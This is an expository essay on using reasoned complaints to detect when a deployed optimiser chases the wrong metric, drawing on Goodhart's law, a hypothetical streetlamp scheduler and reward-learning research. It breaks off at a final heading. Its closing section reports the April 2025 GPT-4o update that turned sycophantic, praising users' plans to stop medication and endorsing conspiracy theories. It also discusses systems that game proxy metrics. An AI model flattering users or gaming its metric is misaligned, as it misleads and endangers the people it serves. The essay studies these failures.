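# Complaints with reasons as a way to find out that an AI system is pursuing the wrong metric

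## Metrics, ratings and objections

Many deployed AI systems work by raising a score. A video site's recommender picks clips that keep people watching, and a dispatch program sends vans wherever they shorten the average wait. The score stands in for something people want that is impossible or expensive to measure directly. Sometimes it is a poor substitute, and the system keeps raising the score while people get less of what they wanted. Written complaints that give reasons are one possible way to discover this. The organisations that run such systems mostly collect star ratings, thumbs up or down, or clicks instead, which can show that people are unhappy without showing that the score is at fault.

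### Why an optimiser needs a metric

An optimiser is a deployed system that chooses its actions to raise a measured score, called its metric. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, start from a standard definition of machine learning, that a program learns if its performance P at some task improves with experience. P has to be a number. In deep learning, which underlies most current AI, training means adjusting a neural network's parameters to reduce a cost function, which typically includes the performance measure. Somebody therefore has to choose the measure before learning starts, and people tend to choose what is easy to record: clicks to measure what readers like, test scores to measure good teaching, and arrests to measure crime.

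In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how central banks had tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by steering quantities that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down once a bank made the quantity its target. Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky point out that deep learning makes a measure the target by definition, so the law ought to matter more there than in banking. Their example is YouTube. Google announced in 2012 that it took longer watching as a sign of happier viewers. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because a viewer who believes that the rest of the media is lying stays on YouTube. That is one critic's account and not a measurement, but it illustrates how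 hours watched can rise for reasons unrelated to happiness.

Raising a metric doesn't always end badly, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out some conditions under which it does. G is the true goal, M is the metric, and ξ is the error that separates them. Optimising harder amounts to keeping only the options whose M lies in a top fraction that shrinks towards zero. If G has a heavier tail than ξ (very good outcomes are more common than very large errors), the top scorers are mostly good options and optimising remains useful. As the tail of ξ gets heavier, the correlation between M and G among the remaining options sinks to zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. If the tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative, and the expected value of G among the remaining options falls as the selection gets stricter. The same type of metric can therefore be harmless or harmful,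 depending on whether its extreme scores come mostly from good outcomes or from errors.

In a laboratory, researchers can measure when a metric stops tracking its purpose. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models for legal reasoning, uses a rolling correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. A value near 1 means that the two are moving together, and a drift towards zero or below means that the model is gaining one without the other. This calculation requires both rewards, but a city or company that has deployed an optimiser usually has only the metric (if it had the true score, it would presumably have used that). It has to learn about the difference some other way, and the people who live with the results are an obvious source.

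Asking the people affected is sometimes enough to show that a metric is misleading. In the 2000s England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours. In a survey of patients, only 69% said they were. But the surveyors already knew to ask about waiting times. Thomas and Uminsky, who retell the case, also mention that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff for the emergency department, which no survey about emergency waits would have revealed.

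### Ratings, complaints and objections

A rating is a single number or choice, such as stars, a thumb or a click. A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction, with or without reasons, so "this is useless" counts. An objection is a written complaint in which someone states what is wrong and why. When ratings themselves become the metric, as they partly did in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, they are an especially poor check on it.

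Affected people are all those whose situation the system changes, whether or not they use it. A cyclist on an unlit road is one of them even if she has never heard of the city's repair app. The objection channel is the route by which objections reach those who can change the system. It might be a web form, a phone line or a councillor's office, but a form that only the crew dispatchers read doesn't count, because dispatchers can't change the metric.

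A person who complains may mean that a result was bad or that the system is measuring the wrong thing. Someone who reports a bad result isn't disputing the metric, so the operator can correct that case or train the system to score higher. Someone who says the metric is wrong is claiming that the system could score perfectly and still fail because of a missing feature, something that matters to people but that the metric doesn't measure. Training the system to score higher won't fix this and may make it worse. *Disentangling Public Participation In Science and Biomedicine* makes a similar distinction between feedback that gives people a part in setting goals and feedback that only gives them a part in tasks. But hardly anyone outside the field writes "your metric is wrong". People describe a bad result, and whoever reads the complaint has to work out whether the metric caused it.

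### The dark streetlamp

In a hypothetical city, a scheduler assigns repair crews to minimise the days until a crew marks a job closed. Residents rate the service from 1 to 5. A resident reports a dead streetlamp. The truck with a lift is busy for eight days, but a crew without one is free in two. The scheduler sends that crew, who can't reach the lamp, mark the job closed and leave. Under the metric, the job counts as taking two days instead of eight. If the resident reports the lamp again and the same thing happens, the city's records will show two jobs closed in an average of two days each, even though the lamp is still broken.

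The resident gives the service a 2. Other people give it a 2 for different reasons, one because a crew blocked his driveway and another because she waited too long on the phone, but these ratings all look the same on a dashboard. Then the resident writes in to explain that the crew came without a lift and couldn't fix the lamp, but the city closed the job anyway. An engineer who reads this could book the lift truck for that lamp, but the scheduler could still close other jobs the same way. Or she could notice that the scheduler gets some of its best scores on jobs that are closed while the lamp is still dark.

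Real cities do measure repair work by how long it takes. New York tracks the average number of days its transportation department takes to repair a streetlight, and the figure rose from 5.3 to 8.5 in the year to June 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Busted NYC streetlights wait longer for repairs after brutal winter*. In the City of Dallas' *Audit of Communications & Customer Experience/311 Service Level Agreements*, the auditor judged the transportation department by how often it met agreed response times, which was 91 percent of the time. (311 is the number that residents of many North American cities call to report non-emergency faults.) Chicago sets a time goal for each step of a job. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) gives the example of a sewer cave-in for which the public at first sees a goal of 20 days, although the goals for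 all the steps add up to 110.

Cities also close complaints without fixing the problem. Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311 calls* (2023) reports that a city audit found departments closing tickets before doing the work. The auditors suggested that staff may have been trying to hit a performance indicator, which the departments believed to be the share of requests closed on time. The evidence on motive is thin, since those departments had never written the indicator down or set targets for it. CBS News' *Despite Being Marked 'Completed' In 311, Pothole In South Chicago Is Still There* describes a pothole that a family reported on March 17. The city marked the job completed on March 30 with the note "no pothole found", but the pothole was still there. None of these reports blames an AI scheduler, but if a scheduler were optimized for the share of requests closed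 on time, any job it assigned could likewise be closed without being fixed.

A high satisfaction rating can leave it unclear whether a service works well. LiveWire Calgary's *Calgary 311* (2024) reports that 90 per cent of citizens in a spring 2024 survey were very or somewhat satisfied with the city's 311 service, while a 2021 audit had found departments inconsistent about what closing a request meant. Both findings could be accurate, because the city may have improved in the three years between them, or people may have been rating a polite phone call and not the repair. The satisfaction figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

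The invented city relies on the "closed" status because it is free and immediate, whereas checking that the lamp is lit requires somebody to go and look after dark. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists both qualities among those of an ideal metric, along with being understandable, fair and incorruptible, and concedes that real metrics often fall well short. San Diego takes a halfway measure by posting time-stamped photographs of finished work for some requests, but a city is unlikely to pay for those until it has a reason to doubt the word "closed".

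### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with a firm, a school or a state. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can say that they are unhappy, which he called voice. Economists had mostly trusted exit. Milton Friedman wanted parents to express their views of a school by moving their children to another, and Hirschman replied that stating those views would be more direct.

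Hirschman's follow-up article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980, first published in 1974), makes a stronger case for voice. One of its examples is day care for small children. Parents find the quality hard to judge, and the providers don't quite know what good day care is either, because the demand arose before anyone had learned how to meet it. The producer needs to be educated, and voice does that well because its information is "rich and detailed", compared with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". If all suppliers are equally bad and customers circle among them, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so exit may not even reveal that anyone is unhappy. *Household Response to Inadequate Sewerage and Garbage Collection Services in Abuja, Nigeria* applies the idea to a utility, which can lose users and revenue without ever learning why the users left.

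The people who choose a metric are often in the position of those day-care providers. The engineers in the invented city simply hadn't thought of lifts when they chose "days until closed", and they weren't hiding anything. Their residents have almost no exit, because nobody moves house over one lamp. Residents can stop reporting, but that makes the city's figures look better. A rating is better than silence because it registers discontent, but it gives nearly as little information about the cause as exit does.

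Hirschman also explained why people use voice too little. Complaining takes time and effort, and anyone who wants a well-lit street can leave it to a neighbour. On this view, much apparent apathy is real interest combined with the hope that someone else will complain. He thought that complaining becomes less of a burden, and can even be satisfying, when the public interest is at stake, so that buyers respond to an ugly car with exit but to a dangerous one with voice. Poor street lighting should therefore draw a fair number of complaints. One young man in Brooklyn told Chen that his mother no longer wants to go out after sundown. Still, Hirschman based this idea on protests and shareholder campaigns, and it describes a tendency at best. If nobody on a street complains, the street may be well lit or its residents may have given up.

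A complaint can be ignored even when its reasons are good. In 2017 the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model of Hirschman's scheme and concluded that complaints have power only when the person complaining could also leave. That seems too strong, since people who cannot leave sometimes organise for that very reason, but it is a fair warning against relying on a good argument alone.

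### From an objection to a correction

Thomas and Uminsky, writing about AI, recommend something close to voice. They want organisations to use several metrics at once, because several are harder to game than one, and to pair the numbers with qualitative accounts. The law firm Clifford Chance, for instance, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for its bonuses. They also want a range of stakeholders, including the people a system will affect most, to take part from the time designers first draw up the metric. A later version under the same title (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) added external audits of the algorithms.

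They borrow an argument for qualitative accounts from Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of The New York Times. Nobody can foresee everything that users will go through, so nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture it. Adding metrics helps only with faults that somebody has already imagined. The invented city could easily start counting repeat reports about the same lamp once it knew that crews were closing jobs in the dark, and it would learn that from the resident's letter. Thomas and Uminsky's cases are good evidence that metrics fail, but none includes an organisation that corrected its metric because of people's accounts. The paper also offers little guidance to an operator with a hundred thousand accounts that disagree.

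Several things have to happen before the letter leads to a better scheduler. Someone has to notice the dark lamp, connect it with the closed job and find a channel for the objection. A reader has to understand it as a point about the word "closed" and not only as a request for a lift. Someone has to count it together with similar objections, which takes staff. Chicago's 311 system receives over two million requests a year, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that a unit of two people was responsible for analysis and support across more than 40 departments. The city has to weigh the objection, since most residents may like quick visits and only a few live under lamps that need a lift. It has to check who sent the letters, in case they come from a firm that sells lift trucks. It has to test the claim, for example by visiting a sample of closed jobs after dark and checking whether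 a lift would have made the difference. Finally, someone with authority over the metric has to change it so that the scheduler minimises the days until the lamp works.

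## What a stated reason adds to a rating

The resident with the dark streetlamp gave the repair service a 2 and then wrote in to explain why. An invented example shows why the explanation is useful. Suppose that over a month residents give 40% of repair jobs a 1 and the rest a 4, for a mean of 2.8. An engineer thinks crews may be arriving late or may be closing jobs without fixing anything, and either cause on its own would produce exactly this split. She then can't tell from the ratings which it is, however many she collects.

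### Two causes with the same ratings

The engineer can weigh the causes with Bayes' rule. She multiplies her starting odds between them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a new observation under one cause divided by its probability under the other. A rating of 1 has a probability of 0.4 under both causes, and a rating of 4 has a probability of 0.6 under both, so each has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If she began by thinking slow visits ten times as likely as false closures, a million ratings will make her very sure that the mean is 2.8, but she will still think slow visits ten times as likely.

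Now somebody writes, "They closed the job but the lamp is still dark." Suppose 3 in 100 written comments say something like this when false closures are the cause, and 1 in 1,000 do when slow visits are, because a few people will always confuse two lamps. The comment is then 30 times as probable under false closures. An engineer who started with even odds should now be about 97% sure of false closures. If she started at ten to one in favour of slow visits, she should now be at three to one in favour of false closures. A second such comment would raise that to 90 to one if it were independent of the first, which it wouldn't be if two neighbours were writing about the same lamp.

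If the engineer reads 100 comments and none mentions a dark lamp on a closed job, that is evidence too, and it multiplies the odds in favour of slow visits by about 19. This assumes that people whose lamps stay dark are as likely to write in as people who waited too long, which may well be false.

An exact tie between two causes is unrealistic, so suppose that slow visits lead to 40% of jobs being rated 1 and false closures lead to 42%. Ratings could then distinguish the causes, but the engineer would need about 4,000 of them, on average, to learn as much as she did from one sentence. She would also have to know both percentages beforehand, which she couldn't without having already studied false closures. And a month of bad weather could easily change the share of jobs rated 1 by two points.

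### Asking a second question

One objection is that a tick box could provide the same evidence as a written reason. The city could add a second question to its form, "Was the fault repaired?" Suppose 40% of people would answer no if crews were closing jobs falsely, and 5% if they were only slow. Four noes in ten answers would then be about 260 times as likely if crews were closing jobs falsely as if they were only slow. Tick boxes are also much quicker to count than letters.

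This reply is correct, since any observation that is more probable under one cause than the other will distinguish them, whether or not it is a sentence. But an extra specific question, like an extra metric, helps only with faults that somebody has already imagined. A city that puts "Was the fault repaired?" on its form already suspects that faults in closed jobs may not have been repaired, so most of the discovery has already happened. The city can ask "What went wrong?" without having listed the possible answers. Open and specific questions work well in sequence, because the city can learn from a letter what to ask and then use a tick box to measure how common the problem is.

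The city can also use ratings to separate causes if it is willing to experiment. It could send a lift truck to every lamp for a month, and if the mean rose well above 2.8, false closures would be the likelier explanation. This method needs no letters, but someone has to choose which changes to try, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with each change considered.

### Learning from Language Feedback

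In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) work out how much different kinds of feedback reduce trial and error. In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action from a finite list. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a piece of text, never the reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best action every time. In the invented city, an action is a way of handling a repair, the hidden reward is how much good it did the resident, and the text is whatever she writes afterwards.

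The learner works with hypotheses, which are written descriptions of the situation that are complete enough to determine how good every action is and what feedback it would get. "Crews can close a job while the lamp is dark" would be part of one. A verifier takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. Xu and colleagues compare this to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. A hypothesis that passes hasn't been contradicted yet, but it may still be false.

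In one example, the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner guesses heads and is told "match". A coin that never lands heads couldn't have produced that result, so the verifier penalises the hypothesis of 0 but not the other two. A score of 1 would have given the same information. But if the reply to a wrong guess added that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier could use that too, and a score of 0 or 1 could not have conveyed it.

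Xu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The learner knows how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true, and the true hypothesis is among those it can consider.
- It has a verifier, so it can tell whether a hypothesis fits the text.
- The feedback is unbiased. Individual messages may mislead, but on average no false hypothesis fits them better than the true one.

They don't assume that the learner knows how people come to write what they do. This is useful because no city has this information about its residents.

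The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard a problem is. It is the length of the longest run of actions in which each new action could still settle something, because two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about how good the new one is. If the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback settle nearly everything that matters about the reward.

The formal definition takes two hypotheses, η and η′, and a tolerance ε. For each past action aᵢ, let D(aᵢ) be the expected penalty on η when η′ is generating the feedback, minus the smallest expected penalty that any hypothesis would get on that feedback. A new action a is ε-transfer dependent on a₁, …, aₙ if, for every pair of hypotheses,

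D(a₁) + … + D(aₙ) ≤ ε² implies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε,

where r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. Otherwise a is ε-transfer independent of them. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it. With random text as feedback the dimension is infinite, because the learner can never rule anything out.

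Xu and colleagues' main illustration is a hidden sequence of L steps, such as the steps of a mathematical argument, with |S| options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. A lamp repair could have four steps (which crew, what equipment, what time of day, and what check before closing the job) with ten options each. The resident's sentences in the table are invented, and the orders of magnitude come from Xu and colleagues.

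| Feedback | What a resident might write | Order of the dimension | 10 options, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "It still isn't fixed." | \|S\|^L | 10,000 |
| The first wrong step | "Right crew, wrong equipment." | \|S\|L | 40 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | "They needed a lift." | L | 4 |
| A full demonstration | "Send electricians with a lift in the evening, and have them test the lamp." | constant | 1 |

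These figures come from counting failed attempts. If the learner is told only "wrong", it may have to try all 10,000 combinations, failing 9,999 times. If it knows which step went wrong first, it can keep the earlier steps and change only that one. At worst it tries nine wrong options at each of four steps, failing 36 times. With corrections it fails at most four times, and with a demonstration only once.

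The gap between 10,000 and 40 is partly a result of the all-or-nothing reward. If the resident's rating rose by one star for every correct step, the learner could change one step at a time and finish after a few dozen tries from the ratings alone. So a gap as large as the table's fits tasks where a single mistake ruins the result, and may not hold for others. Lamp repair is one such task, because a crew with everything except a lift can't fix the lamp. Real ratings are also noisy, so the city would need many of them to judge each change.

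Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the text lets the verifier distinguish hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do (up to a constant factor), the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension, an older measure of how hard it is to learn from rewards. By this measure, learning from such text is no harder than learning from a score. It may not be easier either, since a complaint like "This is useless" may meet the condition and still be no better than a one-star rating.

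The HELiX learning algorithm keeps every hypothesis that roughly fits the feedback. If these all agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis. The guaranteed limit on its regret grows with the square root of the dimension, so going from 10,000 to 40 lowers the limit by a factor of about 16. A version built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned its way to one move at a time. But that experiment compared ways of using text and did not compare text with ratings. The feedback also came from game software, whereas people who complain may be annoyed or blame the wrong department.

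### Missing features

The learner in this model can consider any cause that someone can write down. Most optimisers are far more limited. A common design scores a situation s by adding up a fixed list of features, each with a weight:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s).

Each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. The repair scheduler's features might be days until closure, miles driven and overtime. The scheduler can learn from ratings to adjust the θs, for example by putting more weight on days and less on miles, but it can't add a φ for whether the lamp is lit. If dark lamps are causing the bad ratings, it will fit the ratings as well as it can with the features it has, perhaps by sending crews even sooner without a lift.

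Putting feedback into words doesn't always remove this limit. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and the other, who knew what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages. The messages included praise or criticism in 63% of rounds, a description such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and an instruction about what the robot should have collected in 6%. A system learning from the messages has to spread the credit from praise over everything the robot has just picked up, whereas a remark about yellow lets it change only the weight for yellow.

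The researchers' software turned each message into a sentiment score and a list of the features it concerned, then estimated the weights by regression. In tests, the better of their two versions came close to human learners. But the features were all colours and shapes from a list the researchers had drawn up. If a teacher had complained that the robot was too noisy, the software could not have recorded noise as the reason. The researchers also found that teachers mostly described what was wrong while the learner was doing badly and switched to praise as it improved. This is encouraging for anyone who collects complaints, although the teachers were paid to teach, and residents, who aren't paid, may behave differently.

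*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) showed that a request can reveal more than the action it asks for. A traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is choosing one flight, but may also prefer that airline in general. The paper's model inferred preferences from why a speaker would choose those words. It picked better flights in new situations than earlier methods, which converted the words into an action and then guessed the preference from the action. In the same way, "Please send a truck with a lift" requests a particular truck, but it also suggests that the resident would rather have a working lamp than a quick visit.

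Robotics researchers have also tried to detect when a feature is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person pushes a robot arm down so that it carries a cup closer to the table. The robot's list of things that people might want doesn't include height above the table. An ordinary learner would pick whichever item on the list fits the push best, however badly it fits. Bobu and colleagues instead had the robot estimate a confidence value, β, alongside the weight it gives each item. They modelled the probability of a push as proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the cost of the resulting movement under the robot's current hypothesis about what the person wants. A β of 0 means the person might as well be acting at random, and a high β means the hypothesis explains the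 push well. If β is low for every hypothesis, something is probably missing from the list.

The city could run a similar check on its ratings. If days until closure, miles and overtime together explained hardly any of the difference between a 1 and a 4, the engineer would have reason to suspect a missing feature, but she wouldn't know what it was. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a missing feature can be mistaken for noise in people's behavior, especially when the list of features is long and some combination of them always fits fairly well. A city with forty variables in its database could probably find a few that seem to account for the complaints about dark lamps.

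In later work the robot asks for help at this point. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) had a person teach the missing feature by guiding the robot from positions where the feature was strong to positions where it was absent. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot requests a new feature if the estimated confidence falls below a set threshold, and otherwise only updates its weights. This works when someone is there to move the robot's arm by hand. A resident can't guide a scheduler from a lit street to a dark one, but she can name the missing feature by writing "dark" in her complaint.

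*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to compare a movement that a person demonstrated with the movement that the robot would have chosen. The model names a feature to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. A program then learns new weights, checks whether the robot now behaves like the person, and repeats the process if it doesn't. In a simulation where an arm had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop, this method scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) after the researchers moved the destination. Learning directly from the raw data scored 0.40, and a language model that proposed features without comparing movements scored 0.53. When the arm had to keep away from a person, however, the method did no better than a language model that wrote the entire reward by itself (0.66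 versus 0.67).

These programs can compute a new feature only from data that the system already records. Peng and colleagues told the language model to propose features that it could calculate from the positions of the robot and nearby objects. A similar program could use the resident's letter to write code that counts repeat reports about the same lamp, because the city stores those reports. It couldn't write code to check whether the lamp is lit if no sensor or inspector records that. A resident can name a missing feature in a complaint long before anyone can measure it, and measuring it may be the most expensive step.

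The problem of tied ratings also has a counterpart in robotics. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee, and the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. The paper's model gives each feature a weight θᵢ, for how much the person cares about it, and an attention level βᵢ, for how reliably the demonstrations reflect that. The probability of a movement depends on these two values only through their product, βᵢθᵢ. When βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ makes the demonstrations equally probable, so more demonstrations of the same sort don't help determine θᵢ.

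Their solution is to look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, name one of them in a sentence, and ask the person for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. They tested the naming step with 12 people and a real robot arm. Reward scores rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The effects are small, and the conditions were favourable because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants all four goals at the start. Still, watching the robot's behaviour helped people no more than getting no guidance, which lends some support to saying what the problem is. The method can only ask about features on a list of candidates, whereas a person who writes a complaint can bring up something that isn't on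 the list.

### When designers misunderstand what the system will do

The engineers in the invented city wanted working lamps, and they chose a metric that would have served that goal if closing a job always meant fixing the lamp. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a formal account of this kind of mistake, in which people's goals are fine but they misunderstand the system.

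In their account, a person has expectations about how often an agent should reach certain states, such as "never visit this state" or "visit this state at least sometimes". The person also has a model of the task, which covers what the agent can do and what its actions lead to. A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the person thinks the agent might adopt would satisfy all the expectations in the person's model. It is misspecified if at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation in the agent's real environment. The same reward can be both. For example, "minimise days until closed" is human-sufficient for engineers who believe that crews close only finished jobs, but it is misspecified in a city where crews close unfinished ones.

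This account also explains why nobody wrote down a rule against closing jobs on lamps that were still dark. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people leave out states they believe are impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The engineers would have agreed to the rule at once if anyone had suggested it. A resident can supply the rule without knowing anything about schedulers or metrics. She only has to report that her lamp is dark and that the city calls the job done.

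Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward is right in both models. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up the two. Any reward that looks correct to the supervisor therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state. They conclude that searching for the person's single "true" reward makes no sense in such a case, and that the agent should try to satisfy the person's underlying expectations instead.

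The example depends on the supervisor being able to reward only the pressing of a switch, because rewards in this model attach to actions and the agent can't act once it has reached an end state. If she could reward arriving at the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. The invented city can reward an end state, because "closed" is like a switch that a crew presses, but a working lamp is a result. "Days until the lamp works" would have satisfied the engineers when they still trusted the crews, and it would also work in the real city. So the theorem doesn't rule out a good metric for streetlamps, though it is a reason to be careful with any metric that rewards a step in a process rather than its result.

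They also built a program that works out which states the person might want the agent to avoid or reach, looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible expectations, and asks about particular states when it can't find one. In small grid worlds it needed few questions. The highest average was about 14, in a grid of 121 squares. The program is guaranteed not to choose a plan that breaks an expectation, while a simplified version of an earlier method, which treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one, broke between one and six on average. But the simulated user always answered correctly, and the program had the person's mistaken model from the start. A city has no written copy of its engineers' wrong beliefs, so it couldn't calculate which question to ask about streetlamps and depends on a resident to raise the matter unprompted. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models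 (2025)* also deals with this kind of mismatch between what a user and an agent expect.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument for written reasons so far depends on three assumptions: that the system can represent the true cause, that someone reads the text correctly, and that the writer is right. For ordinary complaints, each assumption is doubtful to a different degree.

If the city feeds a letter about a missing feature directly into the scheduler, the scheduler cannot represent the true cause, and the guarantees of Xu and colleagues no longer apply. An engineer who reads the same letter can consider that cause, and so can a capable language model, since it can consider any hypothesis that someone can put into words. The guarantees assume that the true cause can be represented, and whether it can depends mostly on where the letter goes. A complaints office that sorts letters into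 "delay", "staff conduct" and "other" discards the useful detail before anyone considers the metric.

Even a low rate of misreading can weaken the evidence considerably, because the informative sentence is rare. The sentence discussed earlier appears in 3% of comments under false closures and 0.1% under slow visits. If software finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other comments, it will flag about 3.4% of comments under false closures and about 1.1% under slow visits. A flagged comment is then only about three times as probable under false closures as under slow visits, instead of 30 times. In this case, a person can easily correct the problem by reading the flagged comments and discarding the mistakes.

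Consistent misreadings are harder to repair than random ones. Xu and colleagues show that a verifier can make random errors and still lead the learner to the right answer, because the errors average out. If the verifier is consistently biased towards a wrong hypothesis by an amount Δ, the bound on regret gains an extra term of order √Δ for every decision, and collecting more feedback doesn't remove it. An office that files every "my lamp is still out" as a new repair request is making this kind of error. More letters won't correct it, and each one will add another job for the scheduler to close.

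The writer's explanation is the least reliable part of an ordinary complaint. A resident can see that her lamp is dark and that the city has marked the job completed, but she can't see why. She may blame lazy crews, budget cuts or a grudge against her street. If most people blame lazy crews, their letters will on average fit a false hypothesis better than the true one. That violates the assumption of unbiased feedback, and reading more letters would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. The same problem affects the table of repair steps. A correction brings the dimension down to 4 only if it is right, and a resident who has never repaired a streetlamp may confidently recommend a new bulb when the cable has failed.

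A reader can avoid much of this by separating what the writer saw from what the writer thinks caused it. "The job is closed and the lamp is dark" would be useful even in a letter that blames the mayor, because it describes a bad result that the metric counts as good. Most people can report such a result accurately. Their observations are usually closer to "the first wrong step" in the table than to a correction, and are sometimes only "it still isn't fixed".

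The reader can also get the cause wrong. It is easy to invent an explanation for a striking letter after reading it, and almost any letter is highly probable under an explanation designed to fit it. Giving such explanations low odds from the start guards against this. If the engineer would have put the chance of false closures at one in a thousand before she read the letter, a sentence that is 30 times as probable under that cause as otherwise raises the chance to only about 3%. That is far too low to justify rewriting the metric, but high enough to justify sending someone to look at the lamp after dark.

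## Cases in which complaints did or did not expose a wrong metric

Organisations don't always investigate when a complaint gives them reason to. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing a chatbot update four days after it started the release, while users were posting examples of bad behaviour. In 2015 a British patient charity explained why a proposed formula for allocating livers would disadvantage young adults, and the transplant service adopted the formula anyway. Stanford's hospitals and Australia's welfare agency also relied on calculations that the people affected said were wrong. Stanford backed down in about a day, and the Australian government took about three years. The cases differ in how much the outcome depended on the stated reason and how much on the number of people complaining, publicity or a court.

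### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its April update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. This made ratings part of the metric, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

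Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour showed no problems, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the testers named it and no test before release measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

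The testers' reports were closer to complaints than to objections. They were right, but a manager could not check "slightly off", and the testers who were more specific worried about tone and style. If one of them had written "it praised my plan to stop taking my medicine", a colleague could have tried twenty similar prompts the same afternoon. This is easy to say in hindsight, because the testers had no particular reason to try that prompt, whereas a large public will try nearly everything.

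OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, and the public soon noticed the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts in which the model encouraged people to stop their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Some users complained that its answers to quantitative questions had got worse, and others gave it absurd prompts to see what it would praise. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

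Dai and colleagues think that OpenAI noticed because enough people posted about the same problem. OpenAI mentions "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and thanks everyone who spoke up, but it doesn't separate the effect of public posts from that of its own monitoring. Publicity probably mattered a good deal. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was unusually easy to publicise, because it seemed to affect everybody and anyone could produce a funny or alarming example. News of a fault that caused bad advice only for people with one uncommon illness would not spread that way, which is one of their arguments for a formal system that collects individual reports.

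The content of the posts also mattered. More thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have helped, because the ratings were part of the problem. A screenshot of the model praising a dangerous plan provides evidence for the complaint, and an engineer can quickly reproduce the response without relying on the writer's account.

Some of OpenAI's later changes concerned the metric. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be an improvement, but it still measures satisfaction, and a user who enjoys flattery could stay satisfied for months. The changes in the second account seem more useful. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let qualitative evidence of bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The next vague warning from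 a tester should therefore carry more weight, although it would still help if the tester said what was wrong.

### The five-year limit in the British liver score

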